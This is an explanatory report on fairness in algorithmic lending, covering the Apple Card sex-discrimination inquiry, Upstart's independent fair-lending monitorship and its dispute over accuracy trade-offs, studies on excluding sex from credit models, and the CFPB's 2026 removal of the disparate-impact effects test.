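
The department did criticise the companies' customer service and lack of transparency. By the time it reported, Apple's website explained what data Goldman used, and a new programme gave some refused applicants a list of steps that would lead to approval. More than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. Goldman had also briefly tried alternative data, allowing applicants with little or no credit history to let Apple share their record of buying its devices in return for a possible credit limit of up to $2,500. It ended the trial because the data did not improve its predictions.

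### How two spouses get different limits

Lenders score individuals, so couples who share their finances are not entitled to the same credit terms, though many people who complained believed they were. The department found that the spouses in these complaints typically had different credit scores and borrowing records. For example, only one might be named on the mortgage, or one might hold several cards and the other just one. Apple Card also had no authorised users, meaning people who can spend on someone else's account, so a couple who both wanted the card had to apply separately and could compare their offers.

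In an invented example, a lender calculates *z* = −1.5 − 0.08 × (years of credit history) − 0.3 × (number of accounts) and converts it into a probability of default with the logistic function. A husband with 20 years of history and five accounts, one of them the mortgage, has *z* = −4.6 and a 1% chance of default. His wife, with five years of history and one card, has *z* = −2.2 and a 10% chance. The lender assumes that a defaulter will have spent the whole limit, and it sets each limit so that its expected loss is $200. The husband gets a limit of $20,000 and the wife gets $2,000. The calculation does not use their sex or their shared income and savings.

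Length of credit history can predict default among both men and women, so it is not strictly a proxy for sex, but social customs affect who has a long one. Until Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s, US lenders typically required a woman to have a male co-signer. Even now, when a couple puts only the husband on the mortgage, the loan builds his credit record and not hers. The department acknowledged that lawful scoring can perpetuate past discrimination in this way.

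A low credit limit may also affect later applications. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) trained a model to predict default from financial variables alone, leaving out sex and other sensitive traits. The model relied heavily on the borrower's existing credit limit, and the paper concluded that information about sex was still leaking into it.

None of this fully explains Hansson's case. His wife reportedly had the better credit score, and the department did not publish the reasons for her limit. Banks often combine commercial scores with their own, so a higher commercial score does not guarantee a higher limit.

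### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

If Goldman had refused Hansson's wife, it would have had to send her an adverse action notice, the statement of reasons required by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, be the principal ones, and describe factors the lender actually used. A lender must also give notice when it closes a customer's account or worsens its terms, unless it does the same to nearly all accounts of that type.

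Complex models make it harder to explain a refusal, because a lender may not know which of a thousand inputs led to it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) that complexity does not excuse them from giving reasons. Regulation B includes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, and in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) the bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest item when the real reason was something else. If a model refuses an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would probably have to name something like the type of shop.

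The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents covered by its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). In that notice, the bureau said that it now generally avoids issuing guidance, and it did not dispute the content of the documents it withdrew.

The duty still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars never had legal force of their own, and their warning against ticking the nearest item repeated one in the regulation. Lenders have lost the bureau's worked examples and have less reason to expect it to pursue them over vague notices. Other federal regulators and state attorneys general can still enforce the law.

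A lender's notice must name the factor behind its decision but need not explain why that factor matters. The rule would not have helped Hansson's wife, because her application succeeded.

### How a model that ignores sex can still disadvantage women

The New York investigators compared women and men with equivalent records, which assumes that the same record means the same risk for both. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows how that assumption can fail. A model that never receives sex as an input gives the same answer to a man and a woman with identical inputs. An auditor who controls for all those inputs in a regression will therefore find no effect of sex, even if the model overestimates the risk of women as a group.

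Coots and colleagues looked at profit instead. If a lender judges risk correctly, loans to women and men should earn about the same, and a group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much. They examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US fintech platform had arranged in 2019 without human involvement. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but men were the riskier borrowers, so this policy should have made men's loans more profitable.

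The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs and found that it overestimated women's risk. They also had to rely on the platform's estimates of each borrower's sex from first names. These loans were not credit cards, and nothing published suggests that Goldman's model had the same fault. But the department reported no comparison of repayments or profits, so its finding does not rule out that fault.

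### A study of laws that hide sex from lenders

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, tested whether laws meant to protect women can cause this fault. They used records of more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, a global fintech lender, in a country that lets lenders collect and use data on sex. They then trained credit models under three sets of rules for loans other than mortgages:

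- In Singapore, a lender may collect applicants' sex and use it in the model.
- In the European Union and Canada, a lender may collect it but may not use it to decide on individual loans.
- In the United States, a lender may do neither.

The researchers measured discrimination by the difference between women and men in positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may be holding women to a higher standard. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, Ovchinnikov reports that leaving sex out of the model widened the gap nearly 2.8-fold and cut profit by about 0.25%. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports that, in one simulation, letting the lender consider applicants' sex reduced women's rejection rates by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged. Machine-learning models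 were less discriminatory and more profitable than logistic regression.

Ovchinnikov illustrates the cause with work experience. Women repay better than men with the same experience, but they have less of it on average and make up only about a fifth of past borrowers worldwide. Suppose, with invented rates, that 12% of men and 7% of women with three years' experience default, and that the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. A model that includes sex approves the women and refuses the men. A model that excludes sex can estimate only one rate for everyone with three years' experience. If four-fifths of them are men, that rate is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 7% = 11%, and the lender refuses the women too.

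This explanation fits logistic regression better than machine learning. In the machine-learning models, Kelley and colleagues traced the problem to how developers build and select inputs. An input that predicts default well for women but poorly for men can look useless when the model cannot tell women from men, so developers drop it.

The researchers tested four remedies. *Why Talking About Ethics Is Not Enough* (de Oliveira and Ruiz, 2021) quotes figures from an early draft of the study, and the table shows them beside the published results. The figure for guessing an applicant's sex changed before publication, so the other early figures may have changed too.

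| Remedy | Cut in the gap, early draft | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model on fewer men | 9% | Smaller gap, at some cost |
| Train the model on more women | 3% | Smaller gap, at some cost |
| Use sex only to choose the model's settings | 25% | Smaller gap, slightly lower profit |
| Guess each applicant's sex from other data and use the guess | 62% | Gap almost 70% smaller, accuracy nearly unchanged, profit 0.15% higher |

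Rebalancing the data has a drawback because the model still cannot tell men from women. In the invented example, if half the training records came from women, the estimated default rate for applicants with three years' experience would fall to 9.5%. The lender would then approve all of them, including the men, 12% of whom would default.

Of the remedies, guessing an applicant's sex works best but is the hardest to defend. A lender can train a model to guess sex in a country that allows it to collect that information, then use the model in one that does not. Using the guesses in the United States would be disparate treatment, because they are a close stand-in for sex. The guesses were at most 91% accurate, so a creditworthy woman misclassified as a man could still be denied a loan.

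The measure of discrimination also has a weakness, which Coots and colleagues explain for default rates in general. Suppose a lender estimates every applicant's default risk perfectly and approves everyone below 10%. If most approved women have a risk near 3% and most approved men a risk near 7%, the women will repay more often even though everyone faced the same standard. Part of the gap that Kelley and colleagues measured might therefore remain even if the lender were perfectly fair. The 2.8-fold increase is still informative because it comes from comparing models on the same applicants, and the fall in women's rejections is easier to interpret.

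Evidence from a third lender, a large Mexican fintech, also supports letting models take account of sex. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) found in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* that splitting the lender's model by sex could allocate credit more fairly without making predictions much worse.

### The case against collecting it

US lawmakers kept this information from lenders because they feared lenders would use it to discriminate, according to the Center for Financial Inclusion's *Reducing Bias in Algorithmic Decisions Cannot Rely on Blind Approaches*, which adds that the ban also makes discrimination harder to detect. An applicant who has to state her sex on the form cannot know what the lender will do with it.

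A model that uses sex also judges people by their group. In the invented example, a careful man with three years' experience loses his loan because other men default. His complaint would be much like Hansson's, except that sex would actually be the reason for the decision.

Letting lenders consider characteristics such as sex and race would not benefit every disadvantaged group. The model that Coots and colleagues trained overestimated women's risk but underestimated that of Black borrowers, whose loans returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Adding race to the model would have corrected this by raising Black borrowers' estimated risk, and probably their interest rates. If a legislature allowed lenders to use sex because women would benefit, it would also have to decide whether to allow race.

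These objections are much stronger when lenders use an applicant's sex to decide on loans than when they collect it only to test the results. A lender could keep the data away from the people who build its models, although applicants would have to trust it to do so. Kelley and colleagues argue that firms should be able to collect such data at least to measure discrimination, and should be more accountable in return.

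### Why the finding did not end the distrust

De Oliveira and Ruiz, writing a month before the New York report, treated Hansson's charge as proven. Ovchinnikov still used the case as an example of discrimination after the department had cleared Goldman. He said Goldman was cleared because it had not used data on sex, but the department had also compared outcomes for women and men.

One reason is that the department tested whether similar applicants got similar terms, while complainants such as Hansson wanted to know why two people who shared their finances got different ones. A statistical test on 400,000 applicants could not answer that question. The law does not entitle spouses to equal limits, and a clear explanation in the first week might have persuaded more people than a report 16 months later. The department thought the bank could have reduced the confusion by being more open with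 the people who complained.

Some of the remaining distrust is better founded. Evidence from Coots and from Kelley supports people who doubt that ignoring sex is enough to make a model fair to women. The department did not claim to have settled the wider issue, and its head said the inquiry was a reminder of "disparities in access to credit", according to Finextra's *Probe into Apple Card finds no evidence of gender discrimination*.

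Apple and Goldman later gave customers other reasons for distrust. In October 2024 the CFPB found that both companies had misled customers about interest-free payment plans for Apple devices. It also found that Apple had failed to pass on tens of thousands of customers' disputes about charges to Goldman, which mishandled many of those it received. The bureau ordered Goldman to repay customers at least $19.8 million and pay a $45 million penalty, and fined Apple $25 million. The case did not concern sex discrimination or the credit model, but customers had struggled to get mistakes corrected, as Wozniak had complained in 2019.

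## Upstart: three years of outside testing of a lending model

The New York regulator that cleared Goldman Sachs published its conclusion without the statistics behind it. Upstart, a US lending platform, allowed closer scrutiny by sharing data from 2021 to 2024 with an independent monitor, which it had appointed together with two of its critics. The monitor published four reports on its tests, and the work ended in a disagreement over how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model.

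Upstart opened its platform in 2014 to reach people whose short credit histories deterred traditional lenders. Its machine-learning model assesses applicants, partner banks make the loans, and investors buy many of them. Besides the usual credit file, the model used data about the applicant's education, including degree, school and area of study.

### One invented borrower, many universities

The Student Borrower Protection Center, a US non-profit that campaigns for people with student debt, suspected that the school data put Black and Hispanic borrowers at a disadvantage. To test this, the group applied to Upstart for dozens of loans as the same 24-year-old man, a financial analyst in New York earning $50,000 a year, and changed only the university he had attended (KPBS, 2020). According to the group's *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges*,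 Upstart charged him $3,499 more over a five-year loan if he had graduated from Howard, a historically Black university, than if he had graduated from New York University.

The likely reason was that Upstart grouped universities by the average admission-test scores of their new students. In a review published by Senator Warren's office, several senators presumed that Howard's lower average explained the higher price. If so, an applicant with excellent scores of his own would have paid more because of his classmates' lower scores.

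This was better evidence than the Apple Card complaints, because the spouses in those cases had different credit records, while the invented borrower's record stayed the same. But a single invented borrower cannot show how often real Black applicants are disadvantaged, or whether graduates of the two universities repay equally well. Upstart disputed the findings, and the monitor later declined to take a side.

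Democratic senators questioned Upstart and five other companies in February 2020. In July they wrote to the CFPB, asking it to issue guidance, examine lenders and consider enforcement (Senate Banking Committee, 2020). Welbeck and Kaufman (2020), writing for the Center, repeated the accusation that month. By then the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation, had joined the Center in pressing Upstart directly.

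On 1 December 2020 the three parties signed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), which records the groups' concern about an "unjustified disparate impact" on Black borrowers. They appointed Relman Colfax, a civil-rights law firm, as monitor, and it brought in a machine-learning company and a statistician. The two groups could not force Upstart to share its files, so the monitorship depended on Upstart's consent.

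Upstart had already changed how it used school data, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). The company stopped using admission-test averages and grouped schools by their graduates' earnings. It also adjusted the earnings figures for schools where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. Suppose graduates of those schools earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other schools earn $50,000. A minority-serving school whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a school in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000.

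The 80% cut-off excludes many schools. Federal law counts a college as Hispanic-serving if a quarter of its students are Hispanic, but Upstart makes no adjustment for a college where 60% are. Upstart said the federal definitions would have included too many institutions, such as much of the University of California. The monitor tested the model only after these changes and did not try to measure their effect, so its results cannot show whether the old version penalised Howard graduates unfairly.

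### How the model reaches a decision

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes how Upstart evaluates a loan application. Upstart first checks whether the applicant meets at least one partner bank's minimum requirements, such as a certain credit score or no recent bankruptcy. Its model then predicts how likely the applicant is to default and how likely she is to repay early, since investors lose the remaining interest on loans repaid early. A pricing program turns these predictions into an interest rate. If the rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum, Upstart refuses the application.

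Banks refuse applicants whose calculated rate is above their maximum, so the same model can produce different kinds of inequality at different banks. A bank with a low maximum refuses more high-risk applicants, so unequal risk estimates lead to unequal approvals. A bank with a high maximum approves more of these applicants but charges them more. The monitor based its tests on a bank that handled much of Upstart's lending and had the highest maximum rate.

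Upstart does not ask applicants their race, so the monitor estimated it from surnames and addresses. An applicant whose surname and neighbourhood suggested a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. The monitor estimated sex from first names and took age from dates of birth. The race estimates were too unreliable for Native American and multiracial applicants, so the monitor did not test for disparities affecting them.

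### Testing for stand-ins

The monitor first looked for proxies for protected traits. It trained simple models to guess a borrower's race, sex or age group from all of Upstart's inputs. If those models guessed much better than chance, some of the inputs might be proxies. The monitor scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most members of a group and mislabels few other people. It compared these scores with those of random guesses made in proportion to each group's size.

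| Trait to guess | Random baseline | Logistic regression | Random forest (many decision trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitor judged the gains for race and sex too small to be a concern, and no single input stood out as a strong predictor of either. But inputs that measure time, such as the length of a credit history, naturally reveal who is older. To find out whether they were useful only for that reason, the monitor retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on those aged 62 and over, with and without the suspect inputs. Removing them made at least one of these models less accurate. Each model covered only one age group, so the inputs must have carried some information about risk besides the borrower's age group.

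Upstart also caps such inputs, so the model treats everyone above a certain length of credit history alike. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) recommended a tighter cap for unconventional inputs such as graduation year, and Upstart adopted it.

These tests can miss information about race because a machine-learning model combines its inputs, and a combination can reveal race even when no single input does. In a hypothetical example, a lender asks applicants two yes-or-no questions. In each of two racial groups, half the applicants answer yes to each question, but the two answers usually match in one group and usually differ in the other. Neither answer alone predicts race, but a model that checks whether they match can guess it well.

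The monitor could not see how Upstart's model combines inputs, so it said it could not rule out proxies. The random forest offers some reassurance, because it can also combine inputs and still predicted race poorly, but it doesn't show what Upstart's model does with those inputs. The monitor suggested that Upstart keep weighing the benefits of its complex model against those of one that is easier to interpret.

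### Three steps and a ratio

Proxies concern disparate treatment. To look for disparate impact, the monitor followed a legal test with three steps:

1. Does the model harm a protected group disproportionately?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, is there a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that meets the same need with a smaller gap?

In a lawsuit, the lender would have to prove the second point and the person suing would have to prove the third. (The CFPB removed this approach, the "effects test", from its credit rules in 2026.) The monitor assumed Upstart could prove the second point, since predicting repayment is a plausible business need.

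For the first step, the monitor used the adverse impact ratio, which is a protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, the ratio is 30/40 = 0.75. The monitor investigated further only if the difference was too large to be chance and the ratio was below 0.90. If the white approval rate is 40%, the ratio falls below 0.90 when the Black approval rate is under 36%. For prices, the monitor divided the difference between two groups' average interest rates by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary across all applicants. It set the threshold at 0.30.

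US employment regulators use a looser rule of thumb of 0.80. The monitor argued for 0.90 in lending because a lender can easily rebuild an automated model and measure the effect, whereas an employer who replaces a hiring test can be much less sure of the result. The threshold also keeps a tiny loss for one group from ruling out a model that brings a large gain for another. In the monitor's hypothetical example, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

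The monitor did not hold applicants' credit records equal at this step, whereas the New York investigators compared women and men with equivalent records. It reasoned that the way a model uses credit records may be what causes an avoidable gap, so holding them equal can hide the problem. But the ratio then also reflects real differences in ability to repay. The monitor therefore treated a low ratio as a reason to look for a better model, and said that it did not prove discrimination. It added that finding such a gap for at least one group was "not unusual" in its experience with other credit models.

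In early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022, Black applicants were the only group with an approval ratio below 0.90. Women had lower approval rates than men, but their ratio stayed above that threshold. Black, Hispanic and female applicants paid somewhat higher rates, by amounts below the 0.30 threshold. The public reports leave out the ratios to protect Upstart's commercial secrets, so outsiders cannot tell how far below 0.90 the ratio for Black applicants fell.

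The tests covered only people who met at least one bank's minimum requirements. The monitor checked that these requirements did not noticeably change the racial mix of applicants in early 2021. It did not examine marketing, and a lender that advertises mainly to people it expects to approve can have a good ratio because the others never apply.

### Searching for a fairer model

A fairer model can be about as accurate because credit data contain a lot of overlapping information. In a hypothetical example, the number of store cards and the share of a credit limit in use both predict default, and people who look risky on one measure usually look risky on the other. But the number of store cards lowers Black applicants' scores more. If the lender drops it, the approval gap narrows and the model loses little accuracy, because the share of the limit in use carries most of the same information.

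The monitor searched for such models by computer. It tried many combinations of Upstart's inputs, adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, and retrained it each time. It used the estimates of race to measure each model's results, but the models themselves never received race as an input. It would recommend an alternative only if the new model met these conditions:

- it performed about as well as the current model and passed the usual checks on new models;
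- it caused no new significant gap for another group and did not worsen an existing one;
- it did not become noticeably less accurate for one group while helping another.

Two candidate models stood out: Model 2, which narrowed the gap for Black and Hispanic applicants with a small loss of accuracy, and Model 4, which narrowed it further and raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90 but lost more accuracy. The monitor said it would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor never checked whether Model 2 was less accurate for some groups than others, so Model 2 had not been shown to meet every condition.

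### How much worse is too much?

The parties could not agree on the phrase "about as well." Upstart measures accuracy with a secret formula that combines errors in predicting default and early repayment into a single score, where lower is better. Model 2 scored 4.8 points worse than the current model, and Model 4 15.3 points worse.

To calculate the score, Upstart randomly divides its past loans into equal parts. It trains the model on all but one part, measures the error on the part it left out, and repeats this until it has tested every part. The score is the average of the results. The results vary because each part contains different borrowers, and the monitor used that variation to estimate how much the average might change if Upstart divided the loans differently. This estimate, the standard error, was 10 points, which means a new average has about a 68% chance of falling within 10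 points of the old one and about a 95% chance of falling within 20.

The monitor proposed that Upstart accept any fairer model whose average error was within 10 points of the current model's. It reasoned that Upstart had judged the current model good enough knowing that its error might turn out 10 points higher, so a fairer model with that higher error should also meet the company's needs. Model 2 met the 10-point limit. A 20-point limit would also have admitted Model 4, but the monitor thought the narrower range was easier to defend.

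Upstart compares the two models directly. It tests both on the same parts, takes the difference each time, at least 15 times, and asks whether one model is consistently better. The two methods can give opposite answers, as these invented figures show:

| Part of the data | Current model's error | Fairer model's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 984 | 4 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,006 | 6 |
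| 3 | 1,020 | 1,025 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,015 | 5 |
| 5 | 990 | 995 | 5 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

The current model's error varies between parts of the data, with a standard error of about 7 points, because some parts contain borrowers who are hard to predict. Both models do badly on those parts. The fairer model is only 5 points worse on average, so it passes the monitor's test. But it is worse on every part by nearly the same amount, so it is clearly less accurate by Upstart's test.

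Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another, but it does not show whether the difference is large enough to matter, which was the monitor's objection. With enough data, a direct comparison will detect a loss too small to affect anyone. Upstart normally replaces its model only if the new one is at least 1 point better, because smaller gains do not justify an update. It could reasonably ignore losses of less than 1 point too, though Model 2 would still have been rejected.

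The monitor's standard also has a weakness, because the width of its range depends on how much data the lender tests and not directly on the money at stake. When the monitor used 15 parts instead of five, it estimated a range of about 5 points, though it thought this was too narrow because the parts overlapped. A lender with far more data would have a narrower range still, and would have to reject fairer models that a smaller lender could accept, even if the cost to both were the same.

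The law did not settle the argument. Under the official commentary on US credit rules, the test was whether a lender could meet its need "reasonably" as well by fairer means. Some courts required an alternative to be "equally effective", and others asked only whether it would serve the lender's interests. No court had ruled on a case like this one. The monitor thought a court might well accept its approach but conceded that one could choose Upstart's. It also knew of lenders that tolerated larger losses of accuracy. Some accept a fairer model if a standard accuracy measure drops by no more than 5%, the same drop they accept when a model is used on new data.

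### Testing the models on later loans

The monitor tested whether a small loss of accuracy would still matter once a model was in use. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model, and a fairer alternative, on about four years of loans made before December 2018. The alternative scored 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period that were left out of training, but only 0.4 points worse on loans made in the first three months of 2019. When the monitor split the 2019 loans into five parts, the alternative did better on two.

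A likely explanation is that part of a model's advantage comes from patterns specific to the years it learned from, and disappears when the economy and the applicants change. If so, a lender that rejects a fairer model because it scores a few points lower may be giving up fairness for an advantage it won't see in practice.

The experiment is too limited to prove this. It covered a single quarter and used a simplified model. The monitor had also used loans issued up to early 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, so information about the test loans had indirectly influenced the alternative model. The monitor could not tell whether this had improved the alternative's results. Repeating the experiment over several later periods, including a recession, would provide much stronger evidence.

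Both versions were also trained only on people who had received loans through Upstart, so neither score would reflect good borrowers whom the company had wrongly refused.

### What the fairer models would have cost

The monitor also translated accuracy into money. It estimated what would happen if the current model's predictions were exactly right:

| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
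|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Their expected yearly return | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have increased its income at first. The banks and investors would have borne the cost, and Upstart feared they would take their money elsewhere. An investor expecting 10% a year would get 9.55% under Model 2. That reduction is not trivial, and the monitor accepted that a court might count it against the fairer model.

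These estimates probably exaggerate the cost. They are based on the assumption that the current model is always right, so any disagreement with it counts as the other model's mistake. The monitor had evidence against this assumption, since the current model predicted more defaults than occurred on loans from 2017 and early 2018. Both alternatives also overestimated defaults, Model 4 by the least. The estimates also leave out the profit from good borrowers whom Upstart refused.

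A fairer model could harm the people it is supposed to help if it gave them loans they could not repay. Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the current model did at every level of risk. Its poorer overall score may therefore come mostly from being worse at predicting early repayment, which costs investors money but does not hurt borrowers. Model 4 missed more of the people who went on to default but wrongly labelled fewer good borrowers as risky. These results support the monitor's choice of Model 2 more strongly than the argument about standard errors does.

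### Why the choice of standard decides the outcome

A lender builds its current model by looking for the lowest error it can find, so an alternative chosen for another reason, such as a narrower approval gap, will usually have a slightly higher error. Relman Colfax warned that if lenders accepted only alternatives at least as accurate as their current model, they would rarely if ever adopt fairer ones, and even elaborate testing would risk becoming "window-dressing".

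Upstart replied that it depends on accuracy more than an ordinary bank does, because its partners supply the money and choose it for its predictions. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) supports the point about investors, listing inaccurate forecasts of early repayment as a risk to partners' returns and to Upstart's ability to attract new partners. Upstart also forecasts that personal loans made between spring 2023 and early 2024, and in late 2024, will earn less than their targets. It had chosen the models behind those loans for accuracy, so the expected shortfall also fits the monitor's view that conditions after a model goes into use can outweigh small differences between models.

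Neither side persuaded the other, but Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including testing before every update and searching for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below 0.90. It also developed a new search method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model is trained to detect group differences in the first model's results and the first is trained to reduce them. Upstart said the method worked well but, because of its operating cost, planned to use it only when a ratio fell below 0.80 or the model overestimated a group's risk. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would normally keep using the older method. The monitor did not verify Upstart's claims about the new method but recommended using it whenever a ratio fell below 0.90.

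Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit programme, which US rules allowed for disadvantaged groups. It would have offered some applicants lower rates based on where they lived, if partner banks agreed. This would have paid for fairness through an explicit subsidy, without changing the model. The Legal Defense Fund, the Center and the monitor declined to work on the programme or endorse it, but gave no view on its merits.

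The parties announced the end of the monitorship in a joint statement in March 2024 (Upstart, 2024). Upstart's head of government affairs, Nat Hoopes, overstated the findings when he said the monitor had confirmed that the model did not lead to pricing disparities or include variables that implicate race, sex or age. The monitor had found pricing disparities below its threshold, and had said it could not rule out proxies formed inside the model. Ashok Chandran of the Legal Defense Fund concluded that regulators needed to give lenders more guidance. All the parties agreed, and they also called for public data on personal loans, car loans and credit cards like the data US mortgage lenders already publish.

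### Newer evidence on fairness and accuracy

How much a lender must give up to narrow the gap varies by lender. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several credit models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. None of the models received sensitive traits as inputs. He measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. He measured fairness with a ratio similar to the adverse impact ratio, for a disadvantaged group defined by ethnicity and social position.

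Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a ratio of 0.67. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792, but less fair, with a ratio of 0.58. When Alcarva gave some past loans more weight in training to offset the link between group and repayment, the ratio rose to 0.85 and the AUC fell by only 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, which Upstart uses in some cases, produced a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765.

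That last model was both fairer and more accurate than the logistic regression. A lender moving from an older model to machine learning could therefore improve both fairness and accuracy, as long as it accepted slightly less than the maximum accuracy. A lender that already uses the most accurate model, as Upstart tries to, would have to give up some accuracy to become fairer.

Alcarva concludes that the trade-off is weaker than people assume. His figures support that for accuracy, but profit can fall even when accuracy barely changes. Upstart's partners stood to lose an estimated 3.6% of their profit from a model that predicted default equally well. Both of his fairer models would still fall short of the monitor's 0.90, and the last step from 0.85 to 0.90 may require a larger sacrifice than the earlier ones, as Model 4 did.

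Another objection is that a narrower approval gap is not always fairer. If a lender underestimated Black borrowers' risk, as the platform that Coots and colleagues studied seems to have done, approving more of them would mean lending to more people who default. Upstart tests whether its model makes the opposite error, overestimating a group's risk, and considers that error serious. The monitor agreed but treated it separately from disparate impact, because a model can estimate every group's risk correctly and still use inputs that widen the approval gap for little benefit.

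### Upstart since the monitorship

At the end of 2025, Upstart released a version of its model that also learned from past applicants who had borrowed elsewhere, according to co-founder Dave Girouard in the company's *Letter to Shareholders*. He says that accuracy rose across the board, and that the gain was more than 100 times as large on loans Upstart had not previously won. This partly fixes the problem the monitor had pointed out, that the model never learned how refused applicants would have repaid, but the data still leaves out people whom every lender refused.

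Upstart also publishes a yearly comparison of its model with a "traditional" one that uses seven inputs. For its *2025 Access to Credit Report*, the company simulated both models' decisions on everyone who applied in 2025. Upstart's model approved 41% more applicants overall, 52% more Black applicants and 46% more Hispanic applicants. At the same approval rate, it also offered interest rates about a third lower. Upstart built both models, but the comparison is more than advertising because the company trained the traditional model on its own loans and adjusted it to a similar level of risk.

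The results suggest that the model expands credit, and proportionally more for Black applicants, but they do not show whether the approval gap is small. If the traditional model approved 30% of all applicants and 20% of Black applicants (invented rates), Upstart's increases would raise these to about 42% and 30%. The Black approval rate would rise from 67% to 72% of the overall rate, but the gap between the two rates would widen from 10 to about 12 percentage points.

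The yearly report also compares Upstart's model with an older kind of model, whereas the monitor compared it with a fairer version of itself. A model can easily do better than a seven-input formula and still have a larger gap than necessary. The report gives no adverse impact ratios, so outsiders cannot use it to tell whether the gap the monitor found in 2021 has narrowed.

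## The United States drops the effects test for credit

Upstart's monitor searched for fairer models because US credit rules could hold lenders responsible for unjustified gaps between groups, even if the gaps were unintended. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that ends this responsibility under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The rule, which took effect on 21 July, also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The bureau proposed all three changes in November 2025 and adopted them unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

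### From effects to intentions

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended it two years later to race, religion, national origin, age and other traits. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the first regulations, added the effects test in 1977, prohibiting lending practices that disproportionately harmed a protected group without justification.

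The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deletes the effects test and adds a statement that the Act does not provide for it. A neutral criterion now violates the Act only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of that trait.

The word "intention" matters most for machine learning. A lender that picks postcodes as an input because they reveal race still breaks the law, but one whose model finds the same pattern among a thousand inputs probably does not, because nobody intended it. Upstart's monitor tested for such accidental proxies, which might not be violations under the new wording. If a lender learns of the proxy and keeps using it, a court would have to decide whether knowledge amounts to intent. In a 1979 case about public jobs reserved for veterans,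 the Supreme Court held that a state could foresee harm to women without intending it.

The bureau also edited the official commentary on credit scoring, deleting a warning that neutral factors in scoring systems could still fail the effects test. It kept the statement that these systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment.

### What Congress wrote

A year earlier, in an executive order of April 2025, President Trump told the federal government to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The bureau says it re-examined Regulation B in line with that order. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its inspections and enforcement before it finished the rule.

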